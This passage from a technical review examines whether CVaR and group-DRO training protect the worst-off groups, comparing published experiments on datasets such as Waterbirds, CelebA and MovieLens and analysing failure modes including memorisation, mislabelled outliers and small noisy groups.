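To show that CVaR protects the worst-off groups, an experiment must train one model on CVaR and another on the average loss, then compare their losses on the same groups. Chen and colleagues, and Chayti and Fakhouri, use labelled groups, but they compare optimisers and train no model on the average loss. Soma and Yoshida, Papadaki and colleagues, and Du, Wen and colleagues (2026, *PERO*) do train on the average loss, but they apply CVaR to single examples and look at the worst test examples rather than fixed groups.

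| Study | Data | Tail taken over | Average-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Tissue images, product reviews, faces | 30, 1,252 and 16 groups, α = 0.15 | No |
| Chayti and Fakhouri | Film ratings | 7 age groups, α = 0.3 | No |
| Soma and Yoshida | Small standard datasets, handwritten digits | Examples, α = 0.05 and 0.1 | Yes |
| Papadaki and colleagues | Intensive care, employment, digits, faces | Examples, α = 0.1 to 0.9 | Yes |
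| Du and colleagues | Encrypted network traffic | Examples | Yes |

### Labelled groups with a shared objective

*Fairness risk measures*, which proposed group-level CVaR as a fairness objective in 2019, reports that experiments confirmed that the method is viable. It also notes that training on a finite sample can't guarantee perfect fairness on new data.

Chen and colleagues ran larger tests, starting from pretrained networks and using α = 0.15 on three datasets. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from five hospitals, and the network has to detect cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. Hospital and slide together define 30 groups, so the tail holds 4.5 of them. In the Amazon dataset, the network classifies the sentiment of product reviews. Each of the 1,252 reviewers is a group, so the tail holds about 188 groups. CelebA contains more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, divided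 by four yes-or-no attributes into 16 groups, of which 2.4 are in the tail. The network has to predict one of these four attributes, blond hair, so all photographs in a group have the same correct answer.

Chen and colleagues compared SONEX, their smoothed method, with the unsmoothed SONX and with a primal–dual method that learns the group weights. Over three runs each, SONEX reached a lower training loss than the other two on all three datasets, and it had higher test accuracy in the one comparison they plot. All three methods minimise the same CVaR, so the comparison shows how well they optimise it. It doesn't show what the worst groups gained over average-case training or what the other groups lost.

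The Amazon test is also a small trial on a language model, DistilBERT, with individual reviewers as the groups. Each training step draws eight reviewers, and about 27% of steps include nobody from the worst 15%. With a correct threshold and no smoothing, the model would not change on those steps.

### Film ratings from seven age groups

Chayti and Fakhouri predicted film ratings in two MovieLens datasets, one with 100,000 ratings from 943 users and one with about a million from 6,040 users. They grouped users into seven age bands, from under 18 to 56 and over. The model is a table of predicted ratings for every user and film, constrained to stay close to a few shared patterns of taste. The loss is half the squared error for errors of up to one star and grows linearly for larger errors.

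Each model was trained either on the loss of the worst age group or on CVaR with α = 0.3. With seven groups, CVaR gives the two worst groups a weight of 0.48 each and the third-worst 0.05. Nine optimisers were run five times each on every problem, with the same computing time. The table shows test losses on the larger dataset for five of the optimisers. The average weights all seven groups equally.

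| Optimiser | Worst group, trained on worst group | Worst group, trained on CVaR | Average, trained on worst group | Average, trained on CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank–Wolfe with running estimates | 0.435 | 0.437 | 0.384 | 0.385 |
| Frank–Wolfe without them | 0.579 | 0.580 | 0.512 | 0.512 |
| Projected subgradient | 0.482 | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.404 |
| Prox-linear | 0.487 | 0.459 | 0.442 | 0.417 |
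| Smoothed objective (LiNASA+ICG) | 0.580 | 0.578 | 0.516 | 0.515 |

Training on the worst group alone had no clear advantage, even for the worst group. Across nine optimisers and two datasets, CVaR gave a lower worst-group test loss than training on the worst group alone in 11 of 18 comparisons. Most of the differences were below 0.01, about the size of the variation between runs.

The exceptions are the projected subgradient and prox-linear methods, which did better with CVaR on both datasets. On the smaller one, the subgradient method's worst-group loss fell from 0.564 to 0.516 and its average loss from 0.460 to 0.423. One possible reason is that CVaR always spreads its weight over at least two groups, so the direction of training changes less when a different group becomes the worst-off. The difference may also be partly due to step size, which Chayti and Fakhouri tuned separately for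 each objective. On the smaller dataset, the step they chose for CVaR was 20 times as large.

No model was trained on the average loss, so it is unknown how much tail training raises that average. A better optimiser lowered the loss of all the groups by a similar proportion. On the larger dataset, the worst group's loss ranged from 0.43 to 0.59 across the optimisers and both objectives, but it was always between 9% and 14% above the average. On the smaller dataset, it was between 20% and 24% above.

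The worst group's loss differed much more between training and test data than between the two objectives. When training minimised the worst group's loss, the optimiser with the lowest training loss reached 0.353 on the smaller dataset, but the worst group's test loss was 0.514. With ten times as many ratings, the worst group's loss was 0.365 in training and 0.431 on the test data.

The study also tested the Frank–Wolfe method without running estimates of the group losses and their gradients. On the larger dataset, removing them raised the worst-group test loss under CVaR from about 0.44 to 0.58, even though the simpler version completed more than twice as many updates in the same time. Each update used 1,024 ratings per group, which already gives a fairly precise estimate of a group's loss, so most of the benefit of the running estimates probably came from steadier gradients.

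### Average training and the worst test examples

Without group labels, researchers rank a model's test examples by loss and treat the fraction α with the highest losses as the worst-off group. This group can contain different examples for different models, so a lower average loss within it doesn't mean that CVaR training helped the people served worst by a model trained on average loss. The measure also favours CVaR training, which minimises the same quantity.

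In an early comparison from 2020, Soma and Yoshida trained linear models on the small datasets that come with the scikit-learn library and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They compared ordinary training, training on the average of the worst losses in each mini-batch, and their own smoothed CVaR method, all with batches of 512 examples. Their method reached a much lower CVaR than ordinary training and a slightly lower one than averaging the worst mini-batch losses. Its average loss was comparable to that of ordinary training on many tasks, and its accuracy was higher on some.

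On one set of digit images, CVaR training did better than ordinary training on every measure, including the average loss that ordinary training minimises. This suggests that ordinary training had not reached its own optimum. The researchers trained every method for 100 passes over the data, with step sizes of at most 0.01. When all the losses in a batch are above the threshold, the unsmoothed CVaR gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by 1/α. At α = 0.1, the same step size then moves the model ten times as far, so CVaR training may have done better only because it made faster progress.

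For each method, they chose the step size and penalty with the lowest average loss on the validation data, and they reported results on that same data. This makes it more likely that any increase in average loss will be small, because it rules out settings that lower the tail loss but raise the average.

Papadaki and colleagues tested relaxed CVaR on data split among several clients. They predicted deaths in intensive care from the records of 11 hospitals (the eICU dataset) and employment from US survey data divided among 51 places (ACS Employment). They also classified MNIST digits, with one client for each digit, and predicted gender from CelebA photographs divided at random between two clients. The models ranged from logistic regression to an 18-layer image network, and they averaged the results over three runs.

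With a small weight on the average, relaxed CVaR had a lower loss on the worst examples than both FedAvg, the usual average-case method for such data, and a method that minimises the worst client's loss. On MNIST, the latter method is group DRO over the ten digits. Blind Pareto fairness and the objective of Hashimoto and colleagues, both trained with all the data in one place, did about as well as relaxed CVaR on the worst examples, though the objective of Hashimoto and colleagues sometimes had a higher average loss.

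When α was small, FedAvg and the worst-client method had lower average loss than relaxed CVaR, although relaxed CVaR improved both the tail and the average on some datasets. When α was large, all the methods gave similar results. Papadaki and colleagues report the best combination of settings for each method and each α, so the comparison shows what each method can achieve with careful tuning.

### Equal probabilities for everyone

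In a further test on the employment data, Papadaki and colleagues divided the data among three clients by race (White, Black and other) and compared training on the average loss, on the worst racial group's loss, and on relaxed CVaR. The first four rows of the table give each method's cross-entropy losses on the worst test examples. The last row gives the loss, log 2, of a classifier that assigns everyone a 0.5 probability of being employed.

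| Training | Worst 10% of examples | Worst 30% of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.768 | 1.037 |
| Worst racial group | 1.593 | 1.176 |
| Relaxed CVaR, α = 0.1 | 0.713 | 0.698 |
| Relaxed CVaR, α = 0.3 | 0.724 | 0.695 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Relaxed CVaR cut the loss on the worst tenth by 60%, but a classifier that ignores its input would do slightly better in both columns. Martinez and colleagues had predicted this collapse towards a uniform classifier for small α, and Papadaki and colleagues use it to explain the uniform classifier's good tail results.

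The same results give an idea of what the majority could lose under CVaR training. Under average training, the worst 10% of examples have a mean loss of 1.768 and the worst 30% a mean of 1.037, so the examples between them have a mean of 0.67. None of the remaining 70% can have a higher loss than that, so at least 70% of the people in the test data have a lower loss under the average-trained model than equal probabilities would give them. The tail losses don't show how close the CVaR models came to equal probabilities for this majority, since a model can make confident predictions on easy cases without changing its tail loss.

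Papadaki and colleagues conclude that preparing for unknown groups hurts performance less than preparing for the wrong ones. The table supports this only for the worst test examples. It doesn't give the loss for each racial group, which the training in the second row was meant to reduce.

They also report who was in the tail of a model trained with relaxed CVaR. Adding up their figures by race and by employment gives the following shares.

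| | Worst 10% (α = 0.1) | Worst 30% (α = 0.3) | All test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 63.5% | 60.9% | 61.3% |
| Black | 5.5% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| Other | 31.0% | 34.5% | 33.9% |
| Unemployed | 77.0% | 50.6% | 54.6% |

The racial mix of the tail is close to that of the whole test set, so the tail in this case doesn't identify a racial group on which the model performs badly. Instead, unemployed people of every race are overrepresented in the worst 10%. When a model gives nearly everyone a probability close to 0.5, a slight lean towards "employed" is enough to put unemployed people in the tail.

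The CVaR model still gives Black respondents limited protection. They make up less than a tenth of the data, so the basic guarantee at α = 0.1 doesn't cover them, but the model's losses are so even that the weaker bound for small groups is nearly as good. Because the mean loss is 0.713 on the worst tenth and 0.69 on the next fifth, no group with 4.8% of the test data can have a mean loss above about 0.74. However, a model that gave both outcomes equal probability for every person would guarantee every group a mean loss of 0.693, even though it couldn't distinguish between people at all.

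### Predicting which examples belong to the tail

Du and colleagues compare average training, CVaR and group DRO on large pretrained models that classify encrypted internet traffic. Encryption hides the content, so the models have to recognise an application or an attack from patterns in the data packets. The groups in group DRO can be types of application. Misclassified attacks are rare but harmful, so the largest losses matter.

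PERO reduces the computation needed to find the tail, which is the set of examples with the highest losses. A small network predicts the loss of every example in a large pool, and the large model trains only on the examples with the highest predicted losses. The small network learns from the losses that the large model computes on those examples. Exact CVaR training would require running the large model on the whole pool.

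The paper reports the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, as an average over classes and on the worst examples. PERO did better on the worst examples than training on the average loss. It was competitive with or better than other robust methods on both measures, and it used much less computation and memory. The methods differ in how they find the worst examples as well as in their objectives, so these results don't isolate the effect of CVaR.

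PERO also changes which examples are in the tail. The small network predicts the loss from an example's input, without its label, and is trained to minimise squared error. Its best prediction is therefore the expected loss r(x) that Duchi and colleagues use for their feature-level CVaR, so PERO should also be less likely to select an example just because it is mislabelled.

The drawback is that the small network gets feedback only on the examples it selects. If it wrongly ranks some kind of traffic as easy, the large model won't compute losses for that traffic, so the error may go uncorrected.

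### Separating smoothing from the rest of the algorithm

None of these five studies isolates the effect of smoothing. SONEX's lower training loss in Chen and colleagues' tests could come from Adam rather than smoothing. They tuned the smoothing parameter over 0.01, 0.1 and 1. At 1, the rounded part of the plus function covers a range of losses at least 1 wide, which could include most groups' losses under a well-trained classifier. A setting that wide would move the objective towards average training.

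A second experiment in the same paper uses the plus function to penalise differences between men and women in the Adult dataset, and between white and non-white defendants in COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending. The model has to rank people well while keeping the two groups' true positive rates within 0.005 of each other, and likewise their false positive rates, at seven decision thresholds. ALEXR2 with a smoothed penalty ranked people better than SONX with an unsmoothed one, and it met the limits about equally well. But this comparison has a similar limitation, because ALEXR2 used Adam-type steps and SONX used plain ones. The researchers left SONX out of a third experiment because it failed to train their Transformer network.

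The MovieLens results instead favor the unsmoothed method, but they don't isolate the effect of smoothing either. On the larger dataset, LiNASA+ICG, the only smoothed method tested, had a worst-group loss of 0.578 under CVaR, compared with 0.442 for the unsmoothed subgradient method. The two methods also differ in how they estimate losses and update the model. For CVaR, tuning selected a smoothing parameter of 0.001 on both datasets, the lowest value in the search, so LiNASA+ICG used nearly the exact objective.

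Soma and Yoshida compared their smoothed method with mini-batch averaging, which lacks both smoothing and a trained threshold, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of smoothing. Papadaki and colleagues used softplus with a width of 0.05 throughout. That width may have mattered on the employment data, where the worst tenth of examples had a mean loss only about 0.02 above that of the next fifth. With softplus, a difference of 0.02 in loss changes an example's weight by a factor of at most 1.6, while exact CVaR would give the worst tenth full weight and the next fifth none.

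The closest to a direct test is still the sample-level experiment by Jin and colleagues described earlier, which favoured smoothing but did not measure results by group. To isolate the effect of smoothing on labelled groups, one could run SONEX twice, once with the smoothed slope and once with the plus function's own slope, keeping Adam, the running estimates and the batches the same.

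## When does tail training fail to protect the worst-off groups?

Training can reach a low CVaR while the model still performs poorly on the worst-off groups. The network may have memorised its training examples, the tail may contain examples from outside these groups, or a few mislabelled examples may make up most of the tail. When the data has group labels, a small group may also enter the tail only because its loss is hard to estimate.

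### When the training losses vanish

If no loss is negative, the worst fraction α of the losses can't add up to more than the total, so CVaR is at most the mean loss divided by α. A network with a mean training loss of 0.001 therefore has a CVaR of at most 0.01 at α = 0.1. The network's gradients are tiny too. With cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the correct label's score is about a hundredth as large for an example with a loss of 0.01 as for one the network gets completely wrong. Multiplying that gradient by 1/α changes little.

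Large networks often reach this state, because they can fit even unusual examples one by one. Sagawa and colleagues studied how this affects group DRO on Waterbirds and two larger datasets, CelebA and MultiNLI. In CelebA, the label is again blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task for a language model is to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new data.

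| Settings | Waterbirds, average training | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, average training | CelebA, group DRO | MultiNLI, average training | MultiNLI, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

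Under standard settings, both objectives reached at least 99% training accuracy in every group. Group DRO then had no advantage on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. But it did 17 points better on Waterbirds, so how training reaches near-zero loss may still matter.

The strong penalty was 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual one, and early stopping ended training after a few passes through the data. Both kept the networks from fitting every example. Average training then left many of the rare groups' examples unfitted, and its worst-group accuracy fell on both image datasets. Group DRO fitted the rare groups better, and its gains carried over to new data. With early stopping, group DRO lowered average accuracy by at most three points. The stronger penalty did not help on MultiNLI, so the right form of regularisation depends on the model.

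*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces the memorisation to a small share of the network's neurons. Disabling them substantially lowered training accuracy on minority examples but barely changed it on majority examples. *FairDropout* (2025) proposes a fix based on a similar finding. It assigns some neurons to individual training examples, so that memorised details collect there, and switches these neurons off when the model is in use.

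Regularisation also helps in language models. *STaR-DRO* (Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama models on only 448 messages between patients and clinicians to label them, with nine types of communication as the groups. Stronger regularisation lowered the validation loss of all nine groups, from a range of about 0.22 to 0.34 to a range of 0.21 to 0.29.

Another repair uses data that the network hasn't fitted. In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) refitted only the last layer of a trained network, on data balanced across the groups. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% with training images and 92.5% with held-out images. On CelebA, the figures were 87.6% and 89.4%. Wang and colleagues link the larger gain on Waterbirds to its smallest training group, which is much smaller than CelebA's. Memorisation would also explain the larger gain, because a network that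 has memorised the 56 images in that group no longer makes the mistakes on them that it makes on new images.

Smoothing with a fixed width makes this failure worse, because it moves the objective towards average training as the losses fall. For example, once every group loss is below 0.01, quadratic smoothing with α = 0.2 and μ = 0.1 keeps each group's weight within 25% of 1/K. Dividing the losses by the threshold avoids this shift but can't restore the missing gradients.

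### When the tail holds the wrong examples

The sample-level tail can also miss the worst-off groups. Liu and colleagues compared sample-level CVaR with their own method, Just Train Twice, which also needs no group labels in the training data. It trains an ordinary model for a limited time and records which training examples that model misclassifies. It then trains a second model on data in which each of those examples appears many times.

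| Training | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 72.6% | 97.3% | 47.2% | 95.6% |
| Sample-level CVaR | 75.9% | 96.0% | 64.4% | 82.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 93.3% | 81.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |

CVaR raised worst-group accuracy by only three points on Waterbirds. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points but lowered average accuracy by 13, and Just Train Twice did better on both measures.

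This happens largely because most of the tail comes from other groups. On Waterbirds, CVaR did best with α = 0.2, which puts 959 images in the tail. Even all 56 waterbirds on land would make up only 6% of it, and at some points in training the tail contained as few as a fifth of them. The list in Just Train Twice had only about 257 images, and 49 of them (19%) were waterbirds on land.

On CelebA, the best α was 0.0085, which equals the share of blond men in the training data. A tail of that size could have contained all the blond men and nobody else, but it contained 13% of them. The earlier proof still applies at this α, so the blond men's mean training loss can't exceed CVaR, but most of the gradient came from other photographs.

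The tail also changes as the model learns. To test whether this matters, Liu and colleagues updated the list in Just Train Twice during the second training run. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.6% with an update every 50 passes through the data, 72.1% with one every 20, and 77.1% with one every 10. They also tried replacing each listed image with a random one from the same group, and accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. The method therefore seems to depend on steadily emphasizing the right groups, but not particular images.

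The comparison may understate what CVaR can do, because Liu and colleagues trained it by averaging the worst losses in each mini-batch. At α = 0.0085, the tail of a batch of 128 is about one example. A trained threshold and smoothing would make the tail change less abruptly, but smoothing doesn't alter the order of the losses, so images of waterbirds on land would still rank below images with higher losses.

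### Group labels in the validation data

For all the results in the last table, Liu and colleagues chose the training settings using group labels in a separate validation set. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.0% on Waterbirds and 36.1% on CelebA for CVaR, and to 62.5% and 40.6% for Just Train Twice. These figures are all lower than those of the average-trained model in the table. Choosing by average accuracy usually led to weaker regularisation and longer training, which brings back the problem of vanishing losses.

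The validation set can be small. Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with only 119 labelled validation images, but fell to 76.0% with half as many.

Wang and colleagues collected more recent results, including some from their own method, ProME. ProME trains a network without group labels and saves several versions along the way. It then refits the last layer of each version on labelled validation data and keeps the version with the best worst-group accuracy.

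| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| XRM, then group DRO | None (infers the groups) | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation, to choose settings | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Average training, then a refitted last layer | Validation, to fit and choose | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ProME | Validation, to fit and choose | 93.1% | 89.3% |
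| Group DRO | Training, and validation to choose | 91.4% | 88.9% |

Most of these figures come from the original papers, whose procedures differ, so gaps of a point or two mean little. Still, methods that use no group labels in the training data now match group DRO on both datasets. The table includes no CVaR method.

A network trained on average loss does about as well as group DRO once its last layer is refitted. On Waterbirds, its earlier layers had evidently learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer relied too much on the background. The refitting may also matter more than how the rest of the network was trained. Four variants of ProME's first stage differed by 12.2 points on the same dataset before the refit and by 1.25 points after it. This simple repair is therefore worth trying before sample-level CVaR if a few hundred labelled validation examples are available.

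Without group labels, settings can be chosen by the accuracy on groups that the model infers. In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), this estimate ranked the stages of training much as the true worst-group accuracy did on Waterbirds (rank correlation 0.87) and CelebA (0.92). On UMNIST the correlation was only 0.43, although the chosen model still did well.

### Outliers and wrong labels

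Mislabelled examples can also fill the sample-level tail. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) examined the effect on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, by measuring accuracy for four broad, overlapping groups defined by race and sex. CVaR training was less accurate than training on the average loss, overall and on the worst group, and its accuracy fluctuated from one pass to the next. Its training and test losses fell steadily, so the researchers ruled out an optimisation problem.

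They then trained a model on average loss, removed the 200 training examples with the highest losses, and retrained it, repeating this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049 examples. On the remaining data, CVaR training was stable and accurate. When they flipped a fifth of the remaining labels, average training performed almost as well as before, but CVaR training again performed poorly and was unstable.

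*Contextures* (2025) revisits this experiment and considers the objection that examples with high losses need not be outliers. The flipped labels show that wrong labels are enough to cause the problem, but not that the 1,000 removed examples were mislabelled. Removing the hardest fifth of a dataset could stabilise training for other reasons.

DORO, short for distributional and outlier robust optimisation, builds the removal into training. For each mini-batch of n examples, the CVaR version does the following:

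1. Calculate the losses and sort them.
2. Discard the εn highest losses, rounded down to a whole number.
3. Find the best threshold for the remaining losses and take a gradient step on their CVaR.

The objective therefore averages a band of losses just below the worst ones. Because the number of discarded examples is rounded down, ε = 0.01 discards nothing from a batch of fewer than 100 examples.

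The earlier example with ten equal groups shows both the benefit and the danger. A fifth of the examples in every group have wrong labels and a loss of 2.0. The other examples have a loss of 1.0 in group 10 and 0.1 elsewhere. At α = 0.1, the objective depends on ε as follows:

| ε | Discarded examples | Examples in the tail | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Wrong labels | 2.0 |
| 0.10 | Half of the wrong labels | Wrong labels | 2.0 |
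| 0.20 | All wrong labels | Group 10's correct labels | 1.0 |
| 0.28 | All wrong labels and the rest of group 10 | Other groups | 0.1 |

With ε = 0.20, DORO selects exactly the examples that need help. With ε = 0.28, it discards all of group 10. The objective then does nothing to lower that group's loss, so the group may stay discarded. DORO ranks examples only by loss, so it cannot distinguish a mislabelled example from a correctly labelled one in a badly served group.

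Zhai and colleagues tested DORO on three datasets. They defined 16 groups in CelebA and 16 in CivilComments, a collection of online comments to classify as toxic or not.

| Dataset | Worst group, average training | Worst group, CVaR | Worst group, DORO | Average, CVaR | Average, DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 68.5% | 69.4% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% | 82.8% | 92.9% |
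| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% | 89.1% | 90.5% |

On CelebA, DORO recovered most of the average accuracy that CVaR had lost and also helped the worst group. On COMPAS, the methods differed little once the researchers stopped each one at the point with the best worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data. Choosing the model with the lowest CVaR or DORO objective instead gave unsatisfactory results.

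In a test of DORO on CelebA at α = 0.2, worst-group accuracy was highest with ε = 0.005 and fell when ε became too large. The researchers suspect that about 0.5% of the dataset is noise. The smallest group makes up only about 0.8% of the dataset, so at ε = 0.01 DORO could in principle discard all of it.

The theory also offers small groups little protection. Let α be the share of the smallest group and σ² an upper limit on the mean squared loss in the clean data. Zhai and colleagues prove that the worst group's loss is at most the larger of

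3 · (DORO objective) and (3σ/α) · √(ε/(1 − ε))

With σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the second term is 3.0 when the smallest group makes up 10% of the data, which corresponds to a probability of only 5% for the correct label. When the smallest group makes up 0.8%, the term is about 38, which is too large to be a useful limit.

If groups are labelled, training could discard the worst fraction ε of examples within each group, so that no group would disappear. Zhai and colleagues suggest extending their idea to group DRO but leave this to future work. Labelled groups also need protection from wrong labels. Jo and colleagues note that the Waterbirds dataset labels three species of landbird as waterbirds. After they corrected the labels, group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 94.1%, though part of this gain may come from more accurate test labels.

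Later work keeps the same basic repair. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) gives efficient algorithms with error guarantees for training data that contains outliers. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) extends DORO to models that predict how long patients survive. In the usual loss for these models, each patient's term depends on which other patients are still alive when that patient dies, so one can't simply sort the losses and discard the highest.

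Kim and colleagues therefore use two sets of weights. The algorithm chooses the first set to make the final objective low, which reduces the influence of likely outliers. This set can raise a patient's weight to at most 1/(1 − ε) times the original. The algorithm chooses the second set to make the objective high, and it can raise these weights by a factor of at most 1/α. For ordinary losses, the result is the CVaR version of DORO. In their simulations with outliers, training was stable, whereas it was unstable with an earlier method that emphasises high losses without removing any.

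Smoothing does not protect against outliers. It changes the weights of examples whose losses are near the threshold, but an outlier with a loss far above it still gets the full weight of 1/(αn).

### Small groups in the tail by chance

Group-level CVaR depends on each group's mean loss, which is unreliable for small groups. Unlike mini-batch noise, the error in these means comes from the fixed training set, so more passes through the data can't remove it.

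Suppose 100 equally weighted groups all have a true loss of 0.30, and the losses within each group have a standard deviation of 0.5. Half of the groups have 25 examples each and the other half have 2,500 each. The estimated losses have a standard deviation of 0.10 for the small groups and 0.01 for the large ones. At α = 0.1, the tail will almost certainly consist of ten small groups whose examples happened to have high losses. The estimated CVaR is about 0.44, although every group's true loss is 0.30. Weighting the groups by their share of the data would largely prevent this, because the small groups together hold only 1% of the examples, but it would also stop protecting small groups whose true loss is high.

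Smoothing affects this failure only slightly. With quadratic smoothing and μ = 0.1, the weight spreads over about half of the small groups instead of a fifth, and the weighted mean of the estimated losses falls from 0.44 to 0.42. The small groups still have about 98% of the weight. A much larger μ would give the large groups more weight, but only by moving the objective towards average training.

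For the squared average errors in Londschien's CVaR anchor regression, the bias has an exact formula. Let μ_e be the true average error in environment e, σ_e² the variance of the individual errors and n_e the number of examples. The squared average error in the data has an expected value of

μ_e² + σ_e²/n_e

The second term arises because squaring makes errors in both directions positive. With σ_e² = 1, the term is 0.25 for an environment with 4 examples and 0.01 for one with 100. On average, an environment with 4 examples and a true average error of zero therefore looks as bad as one with 100 examples and a true average error of 0.49.

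Londschien suggests subtracting an estimate of the bias, the measured variance divided by n_e − 1. But the variance depends on the model's parameters, and subtracting it makes the objective non-convex, so gradient descent may stop at a poor local minimum. The correction also removes only the average bias. A small environment's estimate varies more than a large one's, so a small environment can still enter the tail by chance.

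Sagawa and colleagues change the losses in the opposite direction. They add C/√n_g to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant they tune. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of a group of 56 images and 0.03 to that of a group of 3,500. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. At C = 4, the small groups gained at the expense of the larger ones.

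The two corrections address opposite errors. Londschien's bias makes a small group look worse than it is, whereas in a large network a small group tends to look better, because the network fits the group's few training examples more closely than it will fit new ones. Held-out losses would show which error is larger if the held-out data contains enough examples from the small groups.

Standard group DRO made the three smaller Llama models less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning did. STaR-DRO gives extra weight only to groups whose running average loss stays high, and it never lowers the weight of the others. It reduced the groups' average validation loss by 14.8% compared with standard group DRO. But a running average only removes mini-batch noise, so it can't help a group whose few training examples are misleading as a whole.

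### Uncertainty within each group

Jo and colleagues warn that a minority group's few training examples may not represent it. During training, they shift each example's internal representation, just before the last layer, a short distance in the direction that raises its loss. The maximum distance, like the uncertainty in a group's mean loss, is proportional to 1/√n_g, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group. The model then trains on the worst group's loss, measured after these shifts.

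In one test on CelebA, none of the blond men in the training data wore glasses, and all of those in the test data did. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, down from 89.3% on the usual split, while the method of Jo and colleagues reached 72.1%, down from 90.4%. In a similar test on Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were waterfowl in training and seabirds in the test. The method's advantage there was smaller, at 93.7% against 91.7% for Group DRO.

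Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, change the input data itself and penalize the distance it moves. They trained on a version of the Adult income dataset in which all education levels were equally common, and tested on the natural mix. Their method reached 61.3% worst-group accuracy, compared with 56.1% for group DRO and 8.2% for average training. The gain over group DRO is about as large as the variation between the ten runs.

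These methods protect a group whose training examples are unrepresentative, but they don't prevent a group from being selected by chance. The changes in Jo and colleagues' method can be largest for the smallest groups, which raises those groups' losses and makes them more likely to receive weight. Both papers test their methods with group DRO. One could use the same modified losses in group-level CVaR, where the cap of 1/(αK) would at least keep a single misleading group from receiving all the weight.
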